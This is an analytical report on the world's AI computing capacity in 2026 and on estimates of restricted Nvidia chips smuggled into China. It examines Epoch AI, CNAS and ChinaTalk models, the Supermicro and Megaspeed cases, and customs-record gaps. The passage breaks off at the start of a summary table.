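The 15% is a lower bound because Epoch looked only for the largest and most visible sites. Searching smaller data centres or getting access to the companies' lists would raise it. Coverage is thinnest in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted computing capacity from Epoch's data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and little is public about the country's computing infrastructure. Researchers are filling some of the gaps. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that a Huawei data centre at Horinger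 in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's largest site.

### The stock in late 2026

The figures above are for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a great deal since. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power chipmakers sell each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown faster, roughly sixfold. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gave a higher rate of 3.3-fold a year for total capacity since 2022, but that average includes the 2023 surge. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, show up in its accounts.

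If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the 10 million H100e sold in 2025 would be followed by about 16 or 17 million in the first nine months of 2026. That would bring the total to about 37 million at the end of September, on course for 45 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its research, includes a November finding that computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that rate to the 15 million of autumn 2025 gives about 40 million, which roughly agrees with the first estimate. Google's supply is growing even faster for now. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

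If each group of owners had kept its share, the 4.5 million remainder would now be about 8 million, with 2 million in China and 6 million elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten's million would be nearly 2 million. But the shares may well have shifted. The hyperscalers' share of the world's computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, which would shrink the remainder if it continued. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, though, Nvidia's other customers grew faster than the hyperscalers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also begun buying TPUs directly, so analysts can no longer assume that every TPU belongs to Google. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to receive about 600,000 TPUs in 2026, equal to some 1.4 million H100e.

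Fast growth creates another gap in the accounts, between chips sold and chips running in data centres. The final buyer may not switch the chips on until weeks or months after Nvidia has booked the revenue. Late in 2025 CoreWeave took about five weeks from purchase to installation, which was fast. Projected sales for the third quarter of 2026 are nearly 7 million H100e. At that rate, if every buyer took five weeks, about 2.6 million would be on assembly lines, in warehouses or in transit on any given day. Inspectors who visited every data centre in the world on the first day of a halt would miss all of them. This gap should close within a few months if chipmakers stop shipping and the companies in the supply chain hand over their delivery records, but chips could more easily go missing during those months.

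Epoch AI's newest data set combines customs records with figures on domestic production to estimate which countries the chips have ended up in, whoever owns them. Since 2022, according to Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. This narrows the search considerably, because the US government could order every owner in the country to declare its chips, including owners that no analyst has named.

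The customs data also provide a check on the ownership figures. Official purchases give Chinese companies only about 5.5% of the end-2025 total. Adding the median estimate for diverted chips raises their share to nearly 9%, close to the 10% from customs data. This agreement is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because the two data sets cover different periods.

Customs records do not identify a chip's final owner, and they may not list a chip as a chip if it crossed the border under a false description. But analysts can compare what two countries recorded about the same trade. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded leaving for China.

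## Estimates of how many chips have been diverted to China

Diverted chips probably account for about a fifth of the 3.36 million H100e in the "everyone else" row. Nobody has counted them, and their owners have more reason than most to hide them from American inspectors. Analysts estimate the total by extrapolating from the cases that reporters and prosecutors have uncovered.

The incentive to smuggle grew in steps. In October 2022 the United States stopped exports to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Nvidia then designed versions with slower links between chips for Chinese buyers, but new rules stopped exports of those in October 2023. Its next model for China, the H20, had about 15% of the computing speed of the best chips on sale elsewhere. From April 2025 exporters needed a licence to sell it to China. The United States eased this restriction in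 July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

### From hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands

Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected only hundreds of controlled chips to reach China that year. They also estimated how many chips could be smuggled in during 2025 if smugglers attempted it on a large scale. Many shell companies buying small batches might get 1,500 chips into the country, and a few cloud companies buying in bulk might get 14,000. Their overall estimate was 5,500, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published later the same month by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a similar estimate of thousands to tens of thousands a year.

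These figures soon looked too low. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the same authors as the 2023 paper, estimates that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, roughly eleven times the earlier model's median of 12,500 for that year.

In the meantime, reporters from six news outlets had found signs of large-scale smuggling, including brokers in China who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for banned single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for the server listings and 400 for the single-chip listings. Applying those averages to all the listings gives 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips, on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings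 may be fake, and the largest deals are unlikely to appear on a public website.

The estimate of 140,000 comes mainly from a different calculation, which multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips. CNAS assumes that there are actually between 38 and 150 and that each sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips, which gives 117,000 chips a year. CNAS then adds a 20% chance that cloud companies were also buying chips in bulk and passing them on, which raises the total. It assigns another 5% to the possibility that its whole framework is wrong. The resulting range is 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

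The sales per seller are the weakest input. When CNAS averaged the news reports, it got about 200 chips per seller a year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of the range it used. At that average, 75 sellers would have moved only 15,000 chips. CNAS had a reason to go higher, since reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and larger operations are better at staying out of the news. But most of the estimate therefore rests on a few large orders. CNAS adds that it studied how smuggling could succeed more than how it could fail, so its numbers probably understate the difficulties.

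Aqib Zakaria's supply-side article in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, extends the series to 2025. It adds 312,000 H100e for 2025, from a similar simulation, to CNAS's figure for 2024. The total is 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Zakaria counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, which is high because CNAS assumed that some of them were A100s, each worth about a third of an H100. Epoch AI converts the same CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e.

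### Starting from the known cases

Epoch AI's April 2026 model is the most detailed so far. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates these flows separately and expects the two estimates to roughly agree.

The first estimate, which Epoch calls the diversion side, starts from twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up about 90% of the H100e total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch counts these as 141,000 H100e. In the other, Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia's auditors could find, which adds 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The remaining ten cases total about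 30,000 H100e.

Epoch then makes two corrections. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so it assumes that about 80% of the reported volume is real, with a 90% interval of 61–94%. Most smuggling probably never becomes public, so it assumes that outsiders have detected only about 25% of it. Applying both corrections to the full list gives

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e.

Epoch's published median for this side is only 530,000, mainly because Epoch also discounts individual cases. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Using the midpoint of each range reduces Supermicro to about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed to about 56,000. With the ten smaller cases included, the list falls to 191,000 H100e and the estimate to about 610,000. Discounts on the smaller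 cases would explain part of the remaining gap, and a detection rate of 29% would close it.

The table repeats the calculation at three detection rates, in thousands of H100e. The "discounted" columns use the midpoints just described.

| Detection rate | Face value | Face value, no Megaspeed | Discounted | Discounted, no Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,260 | 1,370 | 1,530 | 1,090 |
| 25% | 900 | 550 | 610 | 430 |
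| 80% | 280 | 170 | 190 | 140 |

Leaving out Megaspeed lowers the estimate by about 40% at face value and 30% after the discounts. One reason to leave it out is that Nvidia said in October 2026 that it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. The detection rate has a much larger effect on the estimate. Lowering it from 80% to 10% multiplies the figures in every column by eight. The discounted column then runs from 190,000 to 1.5 million, close to Epoch's interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million for this side. Epoch gives the detection interval as 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a note. A ceiling of 60% would raise the lowest figures by a third.

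A strict reading of the evidence could give a lower estimate than any in the table. The Supermicro indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth of servers reached China, which is about 29,000 H100e on Epoch's conversion. Adding the ten small cases and counting nothing for Megaspeed gives about 60,000 H100e, or 0.3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia's view that smuggling is negligible requires a reading about this strict, which is hard to defend because the same indictment says that the front company could not have used the servers itself and that most of them went to China.

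### Starting from the sellers

Epoch's second estimate, based on resales, uses CNAS's method. For 2024, Epoch keeps the range of 38 to 150 sellers. For 2025, it widens the range to 20 to 200, because fewer reports that year included the number of sellers. Epoch generally assumes that each seller sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, which is CNAS's monthly range multiplied by twelve.

For April to July 2025, when exporters needed a licence for the H20, Epoch raises the ceiling to an annual rate of 40,000 chips per seller. The Financial Times had reported that a single seller handled almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the newspaper estimated the whole trade at $1 billion in three months, citing sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge. Epoch converts the $1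 billion to about 44,000 H100e.

Epoch also assumes that sellers' sales are partly correlated, so its model combines a shock that affects every seller with variation specific to each one. If each seller's sales varied independently, good and bad years would cancel out and the total would look more certain than it is. If one average applied to all sellers, a single high draw would multiply across the whole market and make the range implausibly wide.

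Some Chinese companies presumably arrange their own imports without using an open-market seller. Epoch assumes that sellers handle about 82% of the trade and scales up the total to cover the rest. The resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the model multiplies two uncertain numbers, the number of sellers and their volumes, so simulations that draw high values for both give totals in the millions.

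### Putting the two sides together

Epoch combines the estimates by drawing one number from each side and taking a weighted average, with more weight on the diversion side because its cases include specific quantities. It repeats this many times and reports a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That median is higher than might be expected, since an equal-weighted average of 530,000 and 700,000 is 615,000, and extra weight on the lower figure would reduce it further. Averaging pushes the median up because both distributions have a long tail of high values. For example, if each estimate could be 400,000, 600,000 or 1.2 million with equal probability, the median of each would be 600,000, but the median of the average of two independent draws would be 800,000. Epoch acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the interval.

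The narrowing would be justified if the two sides' errors were unrelated, but the two sides share some of their evidence. Five of the twelve cases on the diversion side also appear among Epoch's evidence on resale, including the orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips that CNAS used to set the sales range per seller. Epoch cannot tell how much of the Financial Times' $1 billion consisted of the same servers as the Supermicro case. Both sides also rely heavily on the same few news investigations, so if those reporters were misled, both estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

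If Epoch had instead pooled the simulations, taking each draw from one side or the other, the median would fall between 530,000 and 700,000. The interval would start between 180,000 and 230,000 and end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. Epoch's evidence therefore suggests about 600,000 H100e, though anything from 200,000 to 2 million is possible. In April 2026, Epoch AI added its estimate of smuggled chips to its public data on chip ownership, so people who use those data also rely on these assumptions.

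The similarity between the published estimates adds little confidence because they share inputs. Epoch took its resale inputs from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's total for 2024. Roughly half of the difference between ChinaTalk and Epoch comes from their assumptions about which chip models were smuggled. Epoch estimates that about 466,000 physical chips were smuggled, 23% more than the roughly 378,000 estimated by CNAS and ChinaTalk together. The gap is 47% in H100e because Epoch thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the more powerful Blackwells.

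Epoch estimates that about 280,000 chips were diverted in 2025 alone, which is above the 200,000 upper bound of Grunewald and Aird's 95% interval for that year. Their estimate assumed no new government action against smuggling, so looser enforcement can't explain why it was too low. Nvidia's sales grew faster than forecasters expected in 2023, and Grunewald and Aird had lowered their figures because they felt that large-scale smuggling was harder in practice than it seemed. The 2026 intervals look confident but could also be too low, or too high if analysts have overcorrected.

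### What share of smuggling comes to light

Epoch has no direct evidence for its 25% detection rate, so it bases the figure on detection rates for other crimes. It cites 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and argues that chip diversion resembles financial fraud more than drug smuggling. Investigators who catch a company diverting chips can go through its accounts and find earlier shipments, whereas border guards who miss a shipment of drugs will probably never learn about it.

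The comparison with tax is weak in one respect, because a tax authority can demand records from the people it suspects, while Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. In 2025 CNAS reported that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS's budget for export enforcement was $55 million in 2024. The true detection rate could therefore be well below 25%.

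Large diversions are also hard to hide. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the servers in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand, where the reported buyer is based, has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Since the biggest schemes are the most visible, outsiders may know about a larger share of the chips than of the smugglers, which would push the rate up.

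One way to judge the 25% estimate is by the number of hidden schemes it implies. If outsiders have detected a quarter of the trade, three times as much remains hidden. If the hidden part resembles the known part, it includes about six more schemes the size of Supermicro's or Megaspeed's. A rate of 10% implies eighteen more, and a rate of 80% implies half of one. Each scheme would have required buying well over a billion dollars' worth of servers without attracting prosecutors or reporters. Six seems a lot, though not impossible, and eighteen seems very unlikely. The hidden trade could instead consist of many small dealers, whom resale evidence captures better, but then the two largest cases would tell us little about it.

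The formula also raises the estimate too much when new cases are reported. With a fixed detection rate of 25%, each newly alleged batch of 100,000 H100e adds 320,000 to the estimate. Those chips were in China before the reports, so an estimate that allows for undetected smuggling should already include them. An analyst who adds a case should also raise the detection rate, but nobody knows by how much.

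Before the Supermicro charges became public, Zakaria's simulation for ChinaTalk gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. Afterwards he raised the lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000. Some increase is reasonable, because finding one very large scheme makes it more likely that there are others. But a 30% jump after a single indictment suggests that the earlier version had not allowed enough for undiscovered schemes. Zakaria writes that his results are "most definitely not to be taken as gospel".

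Independent evidence on the size of the whole trade would remove the need for a detection rate. The best example is the gap of more than $3 billion that Juniewicz found in Malaysian trade records. If AI servers account for all of it, the gap would represent roughly 170,000 H100e passing through one country, at the Supermicro case's price of about $18,000 per H100e. That fits Epoch's range but covers too little of the trade to narrow the range much.

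### What the estimates leave out

All of these estimates count hardware that physically entered China. They exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Zakaria estimates at about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. They also exclude chips smuggled to other countries. CNAS cites a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

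Epoch's cases involve only Nvidia chips, so any smuggled AMD chips would add to its total. None of the estimates subtract chips that have broken since they arrived. Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could.

ChinaTalk tried to check its supply count by estimating demand. In the demand-side part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimates how much computing power Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and model training need. He concludes that these workloads imply a total stock of about 2.8 million H100e. Zakaria independently reached almost exactly the same total by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented chips.

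This agreement is almost no evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because Corvino's range is so wide. He divides the number of chips the workloads need by the share of the national fleet that is busy at any time, which he assumes is 20%. His total falls to 1.9 million if the share is 30% and rises to 5.6 million if it is 10%. Zakaria's count would stay within that range if he removed every smuggled chip, which would leave 2.4 million, or if he doubled the number of smuggled chips.

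### Estimates for 2026

None of these models runs past December 2025. If smuggling continued at the pace Epoch estimates for 2025, about 480,000 H100e a year, the 660,000 already in China would grow to about 1.1 million by the end of November 2026.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chip production, suggests a larger number. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker models designed to meet US rules. They did not give a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the figure to "up to 1.5 million" GPUs, or one kilowatt each.

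That conversion is probably too simple, because a chip in a data centre also needs power for the rest of its server and for cooling. Grunewald's figure of more than 100 megawatts for the Supermicro servers implies at least about 1.25 kilowatts for each of the 80,000 chips in Epoch's count. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.2 million chips, or roughly 2 million H100e. If SemiAnalysis counted only the chips' own power, the number of chips would be higher.

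SemiAnalysis's total of two million is above the top of Epoch's interval for the end of 2025. To reach it from Epoch's median, smugglers would have had to move chips about three times as fast in 2026 as in 2025. Epoch's median may also have been too low, or SemiAnalysis may have counted too many chips. Outsiders can't check the data behind SemiAnalysis's total.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses public trade statistics to put suspicious server trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more. It infers that much of this trade consists of AI servers because shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. At the price in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e, bringing the total since 2024 to about 1.3 million. The true number could be lower because the same customs category includes ordinary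 servers. Nanos and his co-authors think the largest flow is re-exports from the United States, which would make the number higher.

Grunewald describes a report by The Information that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. The claim comes from two people who know the alleged organiser. If it is true, this one network carried more chips than all twelve of Epoch's cases combined. Some of the chips may be the ones missing from Megaspeed, so adding the 240,000 to Epoch's list could count some twice. Putting all of them through Epoch's formula would add at least 770,000 H100e to its estimate, which illustrates the problem with assuming a fixed detection rate.

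Legal sales have done little to reduce demand for diverted chips. In December 2025 the US government began allowing exports of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. Enforcement has recently become stricter. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Epoch suggested in April that the break-up of several large operations might also slow the trade.

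Estimates for late 2026 therefore range from about 1.1 million to 2 million H100e. The lower estimate assumes that nothing changed after 2025, and the higher one depends on private data. Across this range, China would have two to four times as many chips outside American records as the AI Futures Project assigns to its hypothetical covert project.

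## What audits, court cases and trade records have found

In the two largest cases in Epoch AI's estimate, US prosecutors have charged three people over Supermicro's servers and are still investigating Megaspeed.

A press allegation may rest on one person's memory. To charge someone with a serious federal crime, prosecutors must convince a grand jury, which normally hears only their side, that there is probable cause. A conviction requires a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that seventeen defendants had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. They did not say how many had been convicted, and none of the largest figures for diverted chips is based on a conviction.

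### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed installs Nvidia servers in data centres in Southeast Asia and rents them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. This was generally legal at the time. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Late in 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to check on the chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 but could not find the other 50,000, or 37%. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

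Stanciuc, who also relies on Bloomberg, gives a different account of the gap, in which Nvidia told US officials that its hardware partners had sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had. Both accounts could be true. If Nvidia's sales list left out 50,000 chips, its staff could have found every chip on the list and still missed those. That would explain why Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be. Such an omission would also fit with Nvidia's reliance on server makers to tell it who bought the finished machines.

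Nvidia's later replies have been more confident, but it has released no figures to support them. In December 2025 it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. In October 2026 it said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and in November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". A month later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia can't be sure it has counted every chip while it is still discovering companies that might hold some.

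The word "substantially" is imprecise. If Nvidia had accounted for 95% of the 136,000 chips, 6,800 would still be unaccounted for. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for this case, that is about 15,000 H100e, enough for a site larger than the 10,000 H100e at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect outside searchers to start struggling.

### What a physical count can establish

A count has to be checked against a reliable total, and the best one in this case came from Malaysian import records, which Nvidia did not control. Stanciuc reports that those records also include at least 17,544 GB300s, a recent Blackwell model, which arrived in November 2025. Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had since let Nvidia send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but new chips worth $787 million are hard to explain as spare parts.

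The November shipment also gives an innocent explanation for part of the gap. The total of 136,000 runs through November, so it probably includes those chips, which would make up about a third of the missing 50,000. Some of them may have been in customs or on a lorry when Nvidia's staff were counting. A chip still missing a year after it lands is much more suspicious than one missing after two weeks, which may only be late.

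Inspectors also need access. Huang told the committee that some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes and that Nvidia met resistance when it tried to examine certain units, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list. In Stanciuc's account, the same lawyer gave a White House official a different reason for the listing, bad publicity. To confirm that a sealed box contains the chips, an inspector has to open it, read the serial numbers and compare them with the maker's.

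Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. The operators may have been mistaken, the servers may have moved after the visit, or Nvidia may have given Washington the wrong names. Publishing the serial numbers found at each site, with dates, would help distinguish between these explanations and would reveal whether anyone had counted the same chip at two sites.

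Even a perfect count covers only the day it is done, and it does not show what Megaspeed's Chinese customers were running on the 86,000 chips that Nvidia did find.

Governments have begun to collect evidence that doesn't depend on Nvidia. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. The next month, its agents and Singaporean officers checked Megaspeed in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 24 November that American companies now need a licence to sell Megaspeed any technology. The blacklisting is an administrative decision and requires no trial.

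Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary sent chips on to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). An export record with a date and a destination would be better evidence of diversion than an empty server rack. But the lack of a record would not clear the company, because smugglers have good reason to avoid creating one.

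Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips and review its export control compliance (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). The inventory could settle much of the dispute if the firm publishes it and checks it against import records. But the firm works for the company under investigation, and it would face the same problem as Nvidia if its starting list were incomplete.

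### The Supermicro indictment

The Supermicro case has stronger evidence that servers reached China. Prosecutors in New York filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

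The $2.5 billion in the indictment is what a company in Southeast Asia spent on servers in 2024 and 2025, while the $510 million is the value of US-assembled systems that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, as Converge Digest reports. Prosecutors give no value or dates for the other servers they say reached China.

Supermicro's invoices should be enough to prove the purchases, but proving the onward shipments requires evidence from the intermediaries, and prosecutors appear to have some. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters report that, according to the Justice Department, surveillance video showed workers moving labels from real servers to dummy ones. If that is true, an inspector who relied on labels could have counted servers that were already gone. Nvidia's claim of "substantially" all would be more informative if the company said whether its staff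 had tested the machines or only looked at them.

According to CFO Dive, each defendant is charged on three separate counts with conspiring to violate export-control law, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. A conspiracy charge concerns an agreement to break the law, so a jury could convict all three defendants without deciding how many servers reached China. The $2.5 billion would then remain an allegation about purchases.

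When prosecutors unsealed the indictment, Liaw and the contractor were under arrest and the sales manager was a fugitive. In November 2026, Grunewald still described the co-founder as charged and reported no verdict.

Singapore has also brought cases. Grunewald reports that prosecutors accuse the head of Aperia, which was among the earliest Southeast Asian companies to become an official Nvidia cloud partner, of leading a smuggling scheme. The executive has pleaded not guilty. In November, Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The servers "may" contain Nvidia hardware. If they do, they would hold about 7,300 chips, at eight per server.

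Nvidia has changed its position on whether its chips are being smuggled. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion to China. At the hearing in December 2026 he conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", and said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

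In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting" them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. This defence concerns what Nvidia knew, and it could be true however many chips were diverted. Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia had deployed software to help detect it by locating chips.

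### The 240,000 chips

The largest single allegation has the weakest support. The Information reported that Chinese companies moved 240,000 banned chips into China, based on two sources who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. They say she helped arrange the shipments, worth at least $7.5 billion.

When Nvidia audited Megaspeed late in 2025, it saw about 86,000 of the company's 136,000 known chips. If those stayed where they were, Megaspeed could have supplied at most about 50,000 of the 240,000 chips, and at least about 190,000 would have come from elsewhere. Some of these could have come in Supermicro servers, which Epoch AI counts as about 80,000 chips. If all of those were part of the same trade, about 110,000 chips would still have no known source.

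That remainder would be larger than either of the two best-documented cases, so either there is a very large scheme that investigators have not made public or the number is inflated. The average price of about $31,000 a chip is plausible for an H100, but someone inventing or exaggerating the total could easily have used a realistic price. No charge or published record supports the 240,000 figure. Singapore's home affairs ministry said police found insufficient evidence of offences by Alice Huang relating to Megaspeed, the Straits Times reports. The ministry said on 31 October that its investigations into the company were continuing.

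### Comparing two countries' customs records

Trade records can reveal diversion that no witness has reported. Malaysian customs records the value and declared destination of exported servers, and Chinese customs records the value and country of origin of imported ones. Both countries use the same international product codes, so analysts can compare the totals. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion in servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in servers going to China.

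Some of the $3.2 billion difference has harmless causes. Importing countries usually count freight and insurance in the value of goods, and exporting countries usually don't. Even if freight and insurance added 10%, they would explain only about $60 million of the difference. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but China's imports averaged $160 million a month, so a month's delay would also explain little.

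A more serious problem is that China generally attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, even if they arrived from somewhere else. Suppose a factory in Malaysia assembles an ordinary server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a customer in Shanghai. China records an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The gap between China's and Malaysia's figures for their trade with each other grows by the price of the server, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

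Analysts can test this explanation by checking whether Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong, and exports from those two places to China, are large enough to explain the gap. They can also check the price per unit, as Nanos and colleagues did for the 2026 trade. Without such tests, the $3.2 billion is good evidence that servers took routes missing from Malaysia's figures for China, but weaker evidence that they contained restricted chips.

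Smuggling through Malaysia could also exceed the gap, which appears only when the two sets of records disagree. The records can match perfectly if the paperwork is false in the same way at both ends, or if the goods pass through a third country that reports them as its own.

Records from one side of a trade are even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* describes a sharp rise in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its export rules. The timing is suspicious, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and Taiwan's export records don't show what Malaysia re-exported.

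C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one eight-chip H100 server. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 400 chips.

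These records are much better evidence of what the shipments contained, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. That rule also explains why the count is so small, since smugglers who name a restricted chip in their paperwork are probably not typical. The gap in the Malaysian statistics is about 240 times the value of the 50 shipments. C4ADS reasonably says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume, but its data can't show by how much.

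### Chips whose new owners are known

Some diverted chips are easy to trace because the buyers published their purchases. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026 (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* describes a similar Reuters search of public documents. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100 chips in July 2025, and Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026. The 12 chips total about 4 H100e. The Harbin purchase falls within the period that C4ADS studied, so it may already be among the 56.

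Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, used a much larger set of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. The records led to 374 companies, including military suppliers, state-owned enterprises and shell companies. Many notices named Nvidia products and appeared openly on official military procurement channels. They are strong evidence that the Chinese military sought restricted chips, though a notice inviting bids doesn't prove that anyone delivered them.

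Private companies have less reason to advertise their chip purchases, but their loans can reveal them. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) says Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack there to the server maker Gigabyte. A firm called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". At the price in Malaysia's import records, 72 of these chips would cost about $3.2 million, so the loan probably had other security too.

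Chinese financing filings also indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Grunewald. The filings indicate that a drone distributor owns the servers and bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, a lender has a record of who sold, owns and uses servers that US officials have lost track of.

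The table lists what outsiders know about the holders of the chips in each case.

| Finding | Reported size | Status of the evidence | Who has the chips |
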